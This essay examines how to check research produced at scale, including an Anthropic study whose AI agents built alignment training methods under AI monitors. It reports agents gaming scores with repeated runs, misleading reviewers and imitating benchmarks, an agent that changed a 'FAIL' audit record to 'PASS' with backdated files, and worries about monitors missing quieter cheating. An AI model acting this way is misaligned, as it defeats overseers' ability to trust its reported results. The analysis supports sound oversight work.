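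One method is a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the price serves as a forecast. Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings, and the markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. Simple surveys of similar experts did about as well. Forecasters tend to be too optimistic. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* reports that their average belief was about 10 percentage points above the observed replication rate.

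Statistical models predict replication almost as accurately as prediction markets do. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) trained a model on features of the original papers, such as sample size and effect size. The model classified about 70% of outcomes correctly, both in cross-validation and on a later set of replications.

Expertise seems to improve forecasts less than one would expect. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), groups of beginners and of experienced forecasters judged 100 claims from early papers about COVID-19, and researchers then attempted to replicate 29 of them. The beginners classified 69% correctly and the experienced groups 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The main advantage of forecasts is that they require few resources. For SCORE, Mody and colleagues (2026) collected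 forecasts for 3,000 papers, about 18 times as many as the replication teams completed, and reported them in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*.

The value of a forecaster's 70% accuracy depends on how common flawed findings are. Where half of all results fail, a coin toss is right 50% of the time. Where 10% of findings are flawed, someone who approves everything is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the flawed ones. Suppose a forecaster reviews 1,000 findings, 100 of them flawed, and correctly classifies 70% of the flawed findings and 70% of the sound ones. The forecaster flags 70 flawed findings and 270 sound ones, so about 21% of the flagged findings are flawed, against 4.5% of the rest. Directing replications to the flagged group is clearly worthwhile, but 30 flawed findings remain among the 660 that the forecaster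 cleared.

The 70% figure also may not carry over to AI-run research, because the models learned from human experiments, where small samples and surprising claims are warning signs. Nobody has a comparable set of replicated AI-run findings, and one purpose of the first replications would be to create one.

### Human, AI-assisted and AI-led checking teams

If AI could check studies, replication projects would have less need to choose among them. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight. Each team tried to reproduce published social science results, find coding errors and propose robustness checks.

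The human-only teams reproduced 94% of the results, the AI-assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer and found fewer errors of every kind. More surprisingly, the AI-assisted teams found significantly fewer major coding errors than the human-only teams, even though they had the same sort of people plus an AI tool. A reviewer who works alongside an AI model may not add a full human check to the model's.

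The 37% figure is out of date. The main results appeared in a 2025 working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, so the teams used models from before then, and Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, have since built an AI-assisted workflow that fetches a study's materials, rebuilds the software environment, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. They applied it to 384 political science studies.

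They drew the 384 papers as a stratified sample of all quantitative papers in three leading journals from 2010 to 2025, so no study had to appeal to a volunteer to be chosen. Automation can therefore remove one of the biases that affected the older projects, although studies with missing data still drop out. The automation applies only to the rerun. The finding that AI-assisted teams caught fewer major errors concerns a harder task, reading code for mistakes. A later section covers how well current AI auditors do this.

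### Random audits after acceptance

The checks described so far were done to learn about existing findings. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, January 2026) proposes audits meant to change what researchers produce. Journals and conferences would audit a random subset of accepted papers, for example by rerunning the code, checking the comparisons or verifying a theorem.

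Their argument starts from *verification pressure*:

Λ = R × C / B

R is the number of claims that arrive in a year, C is the cost of getting decisive evidence about one claim, and B is the capacity for such work. Reviewers can properly verify a fraction q = 1/Λ of the claims, or all of them if Λ is 1 or less. They judge the rest by appearances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is then

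ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

where r compares the noise in those superficial judgments with the real variation in quality.

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, each takes 10 hours to verify properly, and reviewers have 20,000 hours in total. Then Λ is 5 and q is 20%. With r = 1, the correlation is 0.78. If AI doubles the number of papers, q falls to 10% and the correlation falls to 0.74, a drop that hardly anyone would notice.

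Authors' incentives can change abruptly as verification becomes less likely. In the model, an author divides effort between making a claim true and making it look good. Looking good is rewarded only when nobody verifies the claim, so its return is (1 − q) × γ, where q is the probability of verification and γ is the reward for polish. Once this exceeds the return on the first bit of honest effort, the author makes no honest effort. If γ is 1 and that first return is 0.85, the author still does some honest work at q = 20%, where polish returns 0.80, but none at q = 10%, where it returns 0.90. You and colleagues conclude that a venue's good reputation may only reflect a time when checking was easier.

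The proposal relies on a stylised model, and its audits have not been tested at a real venue. Its claim that even a low audit rate deters holds only if the penalty is large enough. At a 5% audit rate, an author with a fragile result keeps the benefit 95% of the time, so the penalty must be more than 19 times that benefit before honesty is the better choice. If auditors miss half the flaws in the work they check, it must be more than 39 times the benefit. Yet the proposal would publish audit results as addenda, to keep the process "corrective rather than punitive". An addendum seems unlikely to be that large a penalty, except perhaps where a reputation is at stake.

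AI agents have no careers to protect, so audits could influence them only if the laboratory fed the results back, for instance into training. That might teach an agent to satisfy the auditor instead of getting the answer right. For a laboratory, the stronger reason to run random audits is probably to estimate how many accepted findings are wrong.

The smaller the share of audits that auditors can finish, the less reliable that estimate is. You et al. propose that venues first check that a paper's main claims come with the code, data or proofs behind them, and send reviewers only the papers that pass. Their aim is to save effort, but the check would also keep auditors from discovering missing details years after publication, as happened in the cancer project.

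## How Anthropic checked 1,601 methods produced by AI researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study in which AI agents invented ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small language models. The agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner left almost all of the checking to software and other AI models. In an auditor's terms, they put controls on every method, scanned the whole population for cheating and tested a few key items more closely.

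### The research

The agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each failure, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix one open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It could repeat this process for up to 48 hours. A shared leaderboard let the agents on a team build on each other's results.

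For each failure, a program scored methods on three to five benchmarks by measuring how much they closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If an untrained model answers honestly 40% of the time and the trained one 85% of the time, the method has closed 45 of 60 points, or 75% of the gap. The program then combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean. Results of 90%, 75% and 40% give 65% overall, and a method that makes no progress on even one benchmark scores zero. The winning methods closed between 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

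Each method and its score make up one finding, such as "this method closes 82% of the deception gap on Gemma-2-2B". Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge.

### Who or what checked each method

Before a method could run, a copy of Opus 4.8 read its code. It approved the method only if the training data contained no benchmark material and did not come from the agent itself or from a larger model. The agent also had to write a short paper describing the method. A second monitor compared this paper with the code, and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out anything needed to reproduce the run. The system then froze the paper before the agent saw any result, so the agent could not change its account of what it had been testing.

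A separate program tested the trained model. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks but never saw the test questions. Each failure also had one hidden benchmark, stored in files that only the testing program could open.

After the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 read every transcript in chunks, including the agents' written reasoning, and rated each chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5. A transcript was flagged if any chunk was rated 4 or 5, and Opus 4.8 then read it in full.

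For each failure, the researchers chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it in two more ways. They applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the replies.

| Check | Checker | Items covered | Closest audit equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review before training | Claude Opus 4.8 | Every method | Control |
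| Comparing the description with the code | A second AI monitor | Every method | Control |
| Scoring on unseen questions | Testing program | Every trained method | Control |
| Scan for cheating | Claude Sonnet 5 | Every transcript | Whole-population screening |
| Full reading | Claude Opus 4.8 | Flagged transcripts | Follow-up of exceptions |
| Larger model and Petri | Testing program; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One method per failure | Examination of key items |

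People inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark before including it. But Chen and colleagues report no human check of the transcripts, and the AI checkers they name were all Claude models, as were the agents.

The tests on larger models are not independent replication either. They reused the agents' own training methods, which is closer to rerunning the producer's code under new conditions. Petri is more independent because its scenarios have nothing in common with the benchmarks, but it tests the trained model, not the agent's explanation of why the training worked.

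An auditor would also compare the population with a second record. The study's score charts show 1,660 methods across the ten failures, 59 more than the 1,601 that the scan covered, and Chen and colleagues do not explain the gap. Power seeking accounts for 37 of the 59. The cause may be trivial, such as a missing file, but it matters whether the transcripts for those methods were scanned. The 1,601 also seem to come only from the ten main runs. A side experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) produced another 1,188 proposals, for which the study gives no cheating count.

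### The 39 detected cases

The scan and the follow-up reading found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent reran the same method, hoping that random variation would produce a higher score. Other agents tried to mislead the reviewer or built training data that imitated a benchmark, and a few did more than one of these. One of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard. None of the 39 was among the methods that the researchers reported.

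The code review could hardly have stopped the repeated runs, because the fault was in rerunning the code and keeping the better score, not in the code itself. A checker can see this only by comparing a submission with earlier ones. A simple control would be to have the testing program recognise identical code and average all its scores.

The 2.4% is the rate of cheating, including failed attempts, so the true share of methods with a materially wrong score could be higher or lower. The scan leaves out honest coding mistakes. A failed attempt at cheating counts among the 39, as does a sound method that the agent reran in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

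That share also includes only the cheating that the scan caught. Anthropic said in its summary of the study that it was "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts at misbehaviour still tend to appear in its written reasoning. This reason is sensible, but it is partly circular if it rests on cases that monitors have caught, since they are less likely to catch an agent that cheats without writing about it. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a future agent might.

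There is also some reason to expect unfamiliar kinds of cheating. The scan's instructions listed ten known kinds and a catch-all category. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that their agents cheated in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and used that instead of solving the research problem.

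### Sampling the 1,562 unflagged transcripts

A random sample of the transcripts that the scan did not flag could show how many it missed. There are 1,601 − 39 = 1,562 of these. Suppose that 1% of them, or 16, contain cheating. If a reliable reader examines 270 chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes none of the 16 is just under 5%. So if all 270 were clean, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that the scan had missed fewer than about 1%. (The simple formula from the section on the auditing standard gives 299. The exact figure is lower because the sample covers a sixth of the population.)

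With at most 15 missed cases, the total would be no more than 54, or 3.4% of all methods. A sample of 59 clean transcripts would leave room for about 75 missed cases, nearly twice as many as the scan found.

Neither the main text nor the appendix on the monitor reports any sample of unflagged transcripts, and neither does the revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Both versions also omit how many transcripts the scan flagged and Opus 4.8 then cleared, which would have given some idea of how cautious the scan was.

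The sample would be affordable. If an expert took an hour to read each of the 270 transcripts, the reading would cost about $40,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers to propose rival methods. They collected 30 proposals and allowed up to eight hours for each, so they may have spent as much as $36,000 on them. Some transcripts would surely take longer than an hour, since they are too long for an AI model to read in one go, and a hurried reader would be unreliable.

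If the researchers found two missed cases in the sample of 270, they would project about 12 in all 1,562 transcripts. They would also learn what sort of cheating the scan overlooks, and could then search every transcript for it.

Missed cases might be concentrated among the winners, because cheating is meant to raise scores. If 1% of the unflagged methods cheated without raising their scores, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of the ten reported methods was affected. If cheating made a method ten times as likely to win, the chance would be about 60%. These ten methods are the obvious key items, and a person should read their transcripts in full whether or not the scan flagged them. The tests on larger models and with Petri make this less urgent, since a method that only exploited the benchmarks would probably have failed there.

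### The best of 150 scores

Even if no agent cheats, the top score on a leaderboard is likely to be too high. The winning method for a failure is typically the best of about 150, and each score contains some random error. The winning method is usually good, but its score also tends to have been raised by random error.

Suppose that all 150 methods really close 50% of the gap, and that random error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will then be about 58% on average. This bias shrinks if the methods differ in quality. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be only about 2 points too high.

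Most of the detected cheating exploited much the same effect. An agent breaks the rules if it runs one method 20 times and keeps the best score, but a team is allowed to score 150 slightly different methods and report the best one. The team also finds better methods this way, which the agent does not, but luck raises the best score in both cases.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' top score is "biased upwards" in their comparison with the best human proposal. The comparison was also uneven for deception because people submitted six ideas and could not revise them, whereas the agents tried more than 150 and saw the score after each one.

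For each of two failures, the researchers ran Petri on four methods from different points on the leaderboard to see how meaningful the top ranks were. Petri's grades run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Failure | Untrained model | Method near the middle of the leaderboard | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Training clearly helped, but the winner did no better than a middling method for deception and only slightly better for prompt injection. Luck in the scores may partly explain this. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the benchmarks may be limited in how much safer they can make behaviour, or that such small models may already have been about as safe as they could get. Four methods per failure are too few to tell. The claim that this kind of training reduces deception therefore has better support than the claim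 that the winning method is the best of the 163.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the deception gap over several runs, compared with 82% in the run it charted. This shows that the search reliably reaches a high score. But if each of those runs also reported its best method, the average contains the same bias. Removing that bias requires retraining with the winning method and scoring the result on questions that weren't used to choose it.

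The hidden benchmarks partly served this purpose. On all ten, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model, and nobody had used the hidden benchmark to rank it. The researchers then used the same benchmarks to choose which leading method to test further, so they regard Petri as the only test that played no part in selection.

Results on one hidden benchmark can also be misleading. In a side experiment, a team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the hidden one, but only 2% on a third, and it made the model worse on a fourth. A checker who had looked only at the hidden benchmark would have concluded that the method worked generally. The main runs were less exposed to this problem because a method had to improve several benchmarks.

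### A weak check on side effects

A method that makes a model more honest but much worse at maths is of little use, so the testing program also gave each trained model 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 instruction-following tests. It rejected the method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these three sets was entirely below the untrained model's interval.

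With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, each interval extends roughly 6 points either side of the score, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are nearly 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues put this threshold at about 11 to 13 points, and say that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

The reported methods came close to that limit without exceeding it. Instruction following got worse for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the method for reward hacking lowered maths scores by 10 points.

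All ten instruction-following scores fell, which is more worrying than any single drop. If training had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about one time in 1,000. The true odds are less extreme, because the ten models answered the same 200 prompts and some started from the same base model, but chance is still a poor explanation. The original abstract describes the agents as "preserving general capability", and the revised one as "largely preserving" it.

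The program could have detected smaller drops with the same 200 questions. It flagged a drop only when two intervals didn't overlap, which is stricter than testing directly whether the difference between two scores is larger than chance would explain. At 70% accuracy, the direct test flags a drop of about 9 points, so it would probably have caught the largest of these drops. Flagging a 3-point drop would take about 1,800 questions. That would be expensive for 1,601 methods but not for ten, so a laboratory could run the 200-question check on every method and the 1,800-question check on those it means to use. It would first have to decide how large a drop it can tolerate, which the study doesn't specify.

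A laboratory's choice of which side effects to measure can also determine which method wins. When the researchers had agents work on all ten dimensions of safety in a 32-billion-parameter model, they added a check for refusing harmless requests. The submission with the highest safety score, 48, failed this check, and the winner scored only 22. Without the check, the winning score would have been more than twice as high, but the model would have been less helpful.

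### A result that did not carry over

The April study is a reason to test important findings under the conditions in which people will use them. Wen and colleagues had nine agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves in the same way, using only their own judgments. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker model, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

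Two of the researchers spent seven days adapting existing methods to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer, and scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 on the same task in a further five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers also applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks. The better one scored 0.94 on checking maths and 0.47 on checking code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse.

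The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within random variation. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* overstated this by describing the results as having "vanished in production". Anthropic calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. If the technical report is right, nobody has published a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

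The failure may not be due to the method itself. The method depends on the strong model already having fairly clear preferences between replies, and in the production data those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely. They had also let the agents request unlimited scores, so the test questions helped determine which method was chosen, and they recommend testing such methods on new datasets.

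For someone deciding whether to use the method in production, the outcome matters more than its cause. No spot check of the code and logs would have predicted that outcome, and a rerun on the small models would presumably have given something close to 0.78 again. Even an independent replication might have succeeded if it had used the same small models. A replication meant to inform a decision about a production model has to use that model or one very like it. This is expensive, so a laboratory can do it only for key items.

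The August study was a partial step in this direction, but the researchers tested the winning methods only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. In a separate trial, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This trial did not test the winning methods from the small models, because it was a new search in which the agent could create training data but not training methods. The 65% is probably somewhat too high as well, because the agent was optimising its Petri score this time and the figure is the best of more than 50 attempts.

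## What partial checks of AI-written research find and miss

Anthropic's researchers did not report checking a sample of the transcripts that their scan had cleared, so nobody can tell how much cheating it missed. Other work from 2026 gives some idea of what AI checkers overlook and how far readers can trust a partly checked report.

### Tracing claims to their evidence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, traced the claims of four AI research systems back to their evidence. They had built one of the systems, XCIENTIST. The systems worked on three tasks: giving AI agents a better memory, forecasting traffic, and training neural networks to solve heat equations.

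A claim can misrepresent the earlier research it cites, describe a different method from the one the code ran, or go beyond what the experiments support. Wang, Li and colleagues call any such mismatch *claim drift*. For example, XCIENTIST was supposed to improve a traffic model by adding a correction to its forecasts, but its first attempt replaced the model. Reporting that attempt's score as the effect of the correction would have been claim drift, even though the score was accurate.

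An automated audit, with the same budget for every system, compared each claim with its source, code or experiments. It marked each comparison as supported, drifted or, if the available evidence was not enough to decide, unverifiable. The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, re-examine all 198 unverifiable records with web access. The table adds up the researchers' counts over the three tasks.

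| System | Records | Drifted at first | Unverifiable at first | Drifted after re-examination | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) | 9 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) | 7 |
| **All** | 706 | 17 (2.4%) | 198 (28.0%) | 52 (7.4%) | 28 |

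The headline "claim drift rate" ranges from 3.6% to 16.7% for XCIENTIST, depending on the task and the kind of comparison, and from 10% to 100% for the other systems. The name is a little misleading because the rate also counts unverifiable records, which account for most of the gap between the systems.

An auditor would recognise this as the problem of missing documents. Under the usual rule for tests of controls, all 198 unverifiable records would count as errors, for a rate of 30%. Dropping them would leave 17 errors among 508 records, or 3.3%. After the re-examination, 52 records had drifted and 28 were still undecided, so the rate was between 7.4% and 11.3%, which is far below 30% but more than double 3.3%.

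Drift was also found more often in records that the first audit could not verify for lack of evidence. GPT-6 Astra could resolve 170 of these, and 21% of those had drifted, about six times the 3.3% rate among records that the first audit could decide. Some of that difference may be because GPT-6 Astra searched more thoroughly than the first audit did. It did not re-examine the 491 records that the first audit had marked as supported, and it might have found drift there too.

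The comparison between systems deserves some caution because XCIENTIST's builders ran the comparison and had designed their system to keep the records the audit needed. The systems also made different claims. Wang, Li and colleagues say their results describe these particular records and do not estimate how often drift would occur in new runs.

People then reviewed 20 selected records and kept 14 of the automated labels. They changed the other six to "supported". In five cases, the reviewers found a run's manifest or final metrics, which the automated audit had lacked. In the sixth, they decided that the audit had read a claim about the literature too broadly. The 70% agreement does not measure the automated audit's accuracy, because the reviewers had more evidence and the 20 records were not chosen at random. The changes do suggest that much of the research that looks doubtful is just poorly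 filed.

### How often AI auditors miss invalid results

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured the misses directly in *ReproBridge*. They had AI agents rerun experiments from 36 machine-learning papers to reproduce 1,029 published numbers. A reproduction counted as successful only if the agent's number fell within a range based on five human reruns and an AI auditor found no serious violation in how the agent obtained it. The agents could see the published numbers, so a close match alone proved little.

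In each audit, one AI agent looked for violations in the code and logs, such as a copied value or a substituted measurement, and another tried to refute its findings. Wang, Meng and colleagues ran the audit once with OpenAI's Codex and once with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Two people then reviewed all 818 outcomes from eight randomly chosen papers, including those that neither auditor had flagged. They judged 39 invalid.

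| | Codex | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid outcomes caught | 31 of 39 | 24 of 39 |
| Invalid outcomes missed | 8 (21%) | 15 (38%) |
| Valid outcomes wrongly flagged | 4 of 779 | 4 of 779 |
| Invalid share of the outcomes passed | 8 of 783 (1.0%) | 15 of 790 (1.9%) |

Before any audit, 4.8% of the outcomes were invalid, so both auditors were well worth using. At the same rates, Codex would flag about 430 of 10,000 results for people to examine, of which around 50 would be valid, and would miss about 100 invalid ones. Adding Claude to Codex might not help much. The pair would still miss eight invalid outcomes if Claude also missed all eight that Codex missed, or about three if their misses were unrelated.

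Thirty-nine outcomes is a small sample, and several could come from the same run. Even if we treat them as independent, Codex's true miss rate could be anywhere from under 10% to over 35%. Misses are also judged against the human labels, so an invalid outcome that both people overlooked does not count as a miss.

These rates affect how many findings a laboratory has to sample. The earlier figure of 59 clean items for a 5% limit assumed a checker that misses nothing. A checker with Codex's miss rate would need 74 clean items to support the same limit, and one with Claude's would need 96. This correction works only if the misses are random. It fails if an auditor overlooks a whole category of error, perhaps because the same model produced the work. (Claude Opus 5 flagged none of the 961 matching results that Opus 5 had itself produced from the papers' original code, while Codex flagged 43.)

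In one case from the study, an agent measured a training time of about 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds. The reported time was a projection to the full dataset, and the agent had edited its files several minutes after the run ended. The measured time also fell within the accepted range, so comparing numbers could not have revealed the substitution. In another case, the scores were genuine, but the accompanying audit record had a "FAIL" changed to "PASS" and included backdated files. Both cases support keeping a copy of the logs where the agents cannot edit it.

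### What a clean partial check is worth

Both studies assessed claims or results one by one, but a release committee usually has to decide whether to rely on a whole report after someone has checked a few of its claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, modelled what the committee should believe if all the checked claims turn out to be true.

Suppose a report contains n claims, and a checker picks b of them at random. A reliable report has no false claims and always passes. An unreliable one has f false claims and passes only if the checker happens to pick none of them. The chance that the first pick is a true claim is (n − f)/n. If it is, n − 1 claims remain, of which n − f − 1 are true, so the chance for the next pick is (n − f − 1)/(n − 1). Multiplying b such fractions gives q, the chance that an unreliable report passes:

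q = (n − f)/n × (n − f − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − f − b + 1)/(n − b + 1)

If two of ten claims are false and a reviewer checks five at random, the chance of checking neither false claim is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or 22%. If two of 80 claims are false, the chance rises to 88% with five checks.

The committee needs the reverse probability, that a report is reliable given that it has passed. If p is the share of reports that were reliable to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

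P(reliable | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If a committee checks five claims in each of 200 ten-claim reports, half of them reliable, all 100 reliable reports pass, as do 22 of the unreliable ones. So 82% of the reports that pass are reliable (100 of 122). If each report contains 80 claims, 88 unreliable reports pass and the figure drops to 53% (100 of 188). The committee started at 50%, so five clean checks on an 80-claim report barely raise its confidence that the report is reliable.

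Bańka and Chudziak tested this on artificial reports assembled from statements in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset whose labels show whether evidence supports each statement. For each setting, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable reports and simulated 20 random checks of each. With two false claims and five checks, confidence in a report that passed fell from 0.820 for reports of 10 claims to 0.532 for reports of 80, while the share of reports that passed rose from 61% to 94%. The pass rate rose because the reports were longer, so a manager watching only that rate would have wrongly thought that quality was improving.

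The experiment tests the arithmetic more than it provides evidence about real research. The simulated checker always chose claims at random and never made a mistake, because it used the dataset's labels. If it had missed 38% of the false claims it examined, as Claude did with invalid outcomes, confidence in the ten-claim report would have been 0.68 instead of 0.82. Confidence also depends on the share of reports that are reliable to begin with. If that share is 90%, checking 5 claims out of 80 and finding none false raises the committee's confidence only to 91%.

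The model can also give the number of checks needed. If relying on a bad report does four times as much harm as relying on a good one does good, the committee needs at least 80% confidence. If half of all reports are reliable and each unreliable one contains two false claims, reaching that confidence takes 5 checks for a report of 10 claims and 40 for a report of 80. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the committee needs 90% confidence, which takes 7 checks for the shorter report and 53 for the longer one.

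### Why auditors don't need bigger samples for bigger ledgers

This differs from the auditing standards, under which the sample hardly grows with the population, because an auditor's sample usually tests whether more than some *percentage* of the items are wrong. In Bańka and Chudziak's main case, the *number* of errors stays at two however long the report becomes.

The table shows how many random checks it takes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false item.

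| Items in the population | If 5% are false | If two are false |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31 | 31 |
| 400 | 55 | 311 |
| 4,000 | 58 | 3,106 |

At 40 items, 5% is two items, so the columns agree. In larger populations, the middle column barely grows, while the last one stays at about 78% of the population. Bańka and Chudziak found the same contrast when they let the number of errors grow with report length. When 20% of the claims in every unreliable report were false, confidence after five clean checks fell only from 0.819 at 10 claims to 0.761 at 80.

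How much to check depends on which errors would change the decision. A laboratory that wants to know whether its agents' findings are good enough to guide further research can tolerate a small percentage of errors, so a sample of fixed size is enough. But a safety report may contain an 80-step argument that a model is safe to release, and an error in any step could break the argument. If one step is false, checking five at random has a 6% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take 76 checks, so the checker might as well read all 80 steps.

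Sampling only the claims that matter takes less work. Suppose 12 of the 80 claims support the conclusion. If both false claims are among those 12, five checks drawn from them give 76% confidence after a pass, compared with 53% when the checker draws from all 80. These 12 are the report's key items, and a checker with more time would examine them all. This method depends on identifying the key items correctly, and the producer should not be the only one to identify them. An agent that learned to pass random checks could pad its reports with true but trivial statements.

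### A reviewer that checks everything or nothing

All of this assumes that the checker examines the planned number of claims. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested what an AI reviewer does when it can choose how many to check. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short briefs, each with nine financial figures about three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some briefs and none in the others. The reviewer could look up any figure in the companies' filings. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for an error that reached the client.

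Looking up all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes. Skipping the check lost an average of 12 minutes if 2% of briefs contained an error, and 60 minutes if 10% did. The break-even point was an error rate of 4.5%. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer looked up either no figures or all nine in 96% of 120 reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up no figures in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it looked up all nine in about half, and at 10% or higher it always looked up all nine.

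The reviewer followed the arithmetic in its instructions but used partial checks too little. In a separate test that fixed the number of lookups, it caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A single random lookup would have found the faulty line only 15% of the time, so the reviewer chose where to look better than chance. These figures are rough because each lookup limit was tested on only 25 faulty briefs.

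Partial checking is dangerous when the reviewer underestimates the risk of errors. Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made seven fewer lookups on average than when it was told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none. Using the time values in the instructions, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later damage. It still corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so the misses came from checking less. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

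The study was small and used one model and artificial errors. Still, a laboratory can easily avoid the problem by setting the number of checks in advance and having a program count them, instead of leaving the reviewer to decide how much checking a finding deserves.

A laboratory could also use data like Lijo's to justify checking less. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs can be treated as independent, the true error rate is below about 2% with 95% confidence, under the break-even point of 4.5%. Skipping the review would have been reasonable for similar briefs at the same stakes, but only because someone had already checked these 140.

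### Sorting 719 manuscripts by what a computer has checked

AI-generated mathematics offers a way to group research before sampling it. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems it gave its model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three, leaving 719. A valid proof stays valid however many other problems the model failed to solve, though failed attempts might weaken a statistical result.

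OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it published versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) report in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and they quote OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and about 216 do not.

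The two groups need different checks. If a result has a Lean proof, nobody has to search the argument for mistakes, but someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. This can be quick. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement of one major result, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. At an hour each, one person could compare all 156 statements in about a month, so sampling would be unnecessary. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

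For the other 216, an expert has to read the whole proof. Showing that fewer than 5% are wrong would require checking 51 randomly chosen proofs and finding no errors, and some of the manuscripts are very long. Before sampling, a checker would also set aside the results that others depend on, to check them separately. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results in the release. An error in either could undermine more than one manuscript.

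Most AI safety research has no equivalent of a Lean proof, but it still comes with automatic checks of different strengths. The table adapts part of Eigner and colleagues' list of what several kinds of software can establish.

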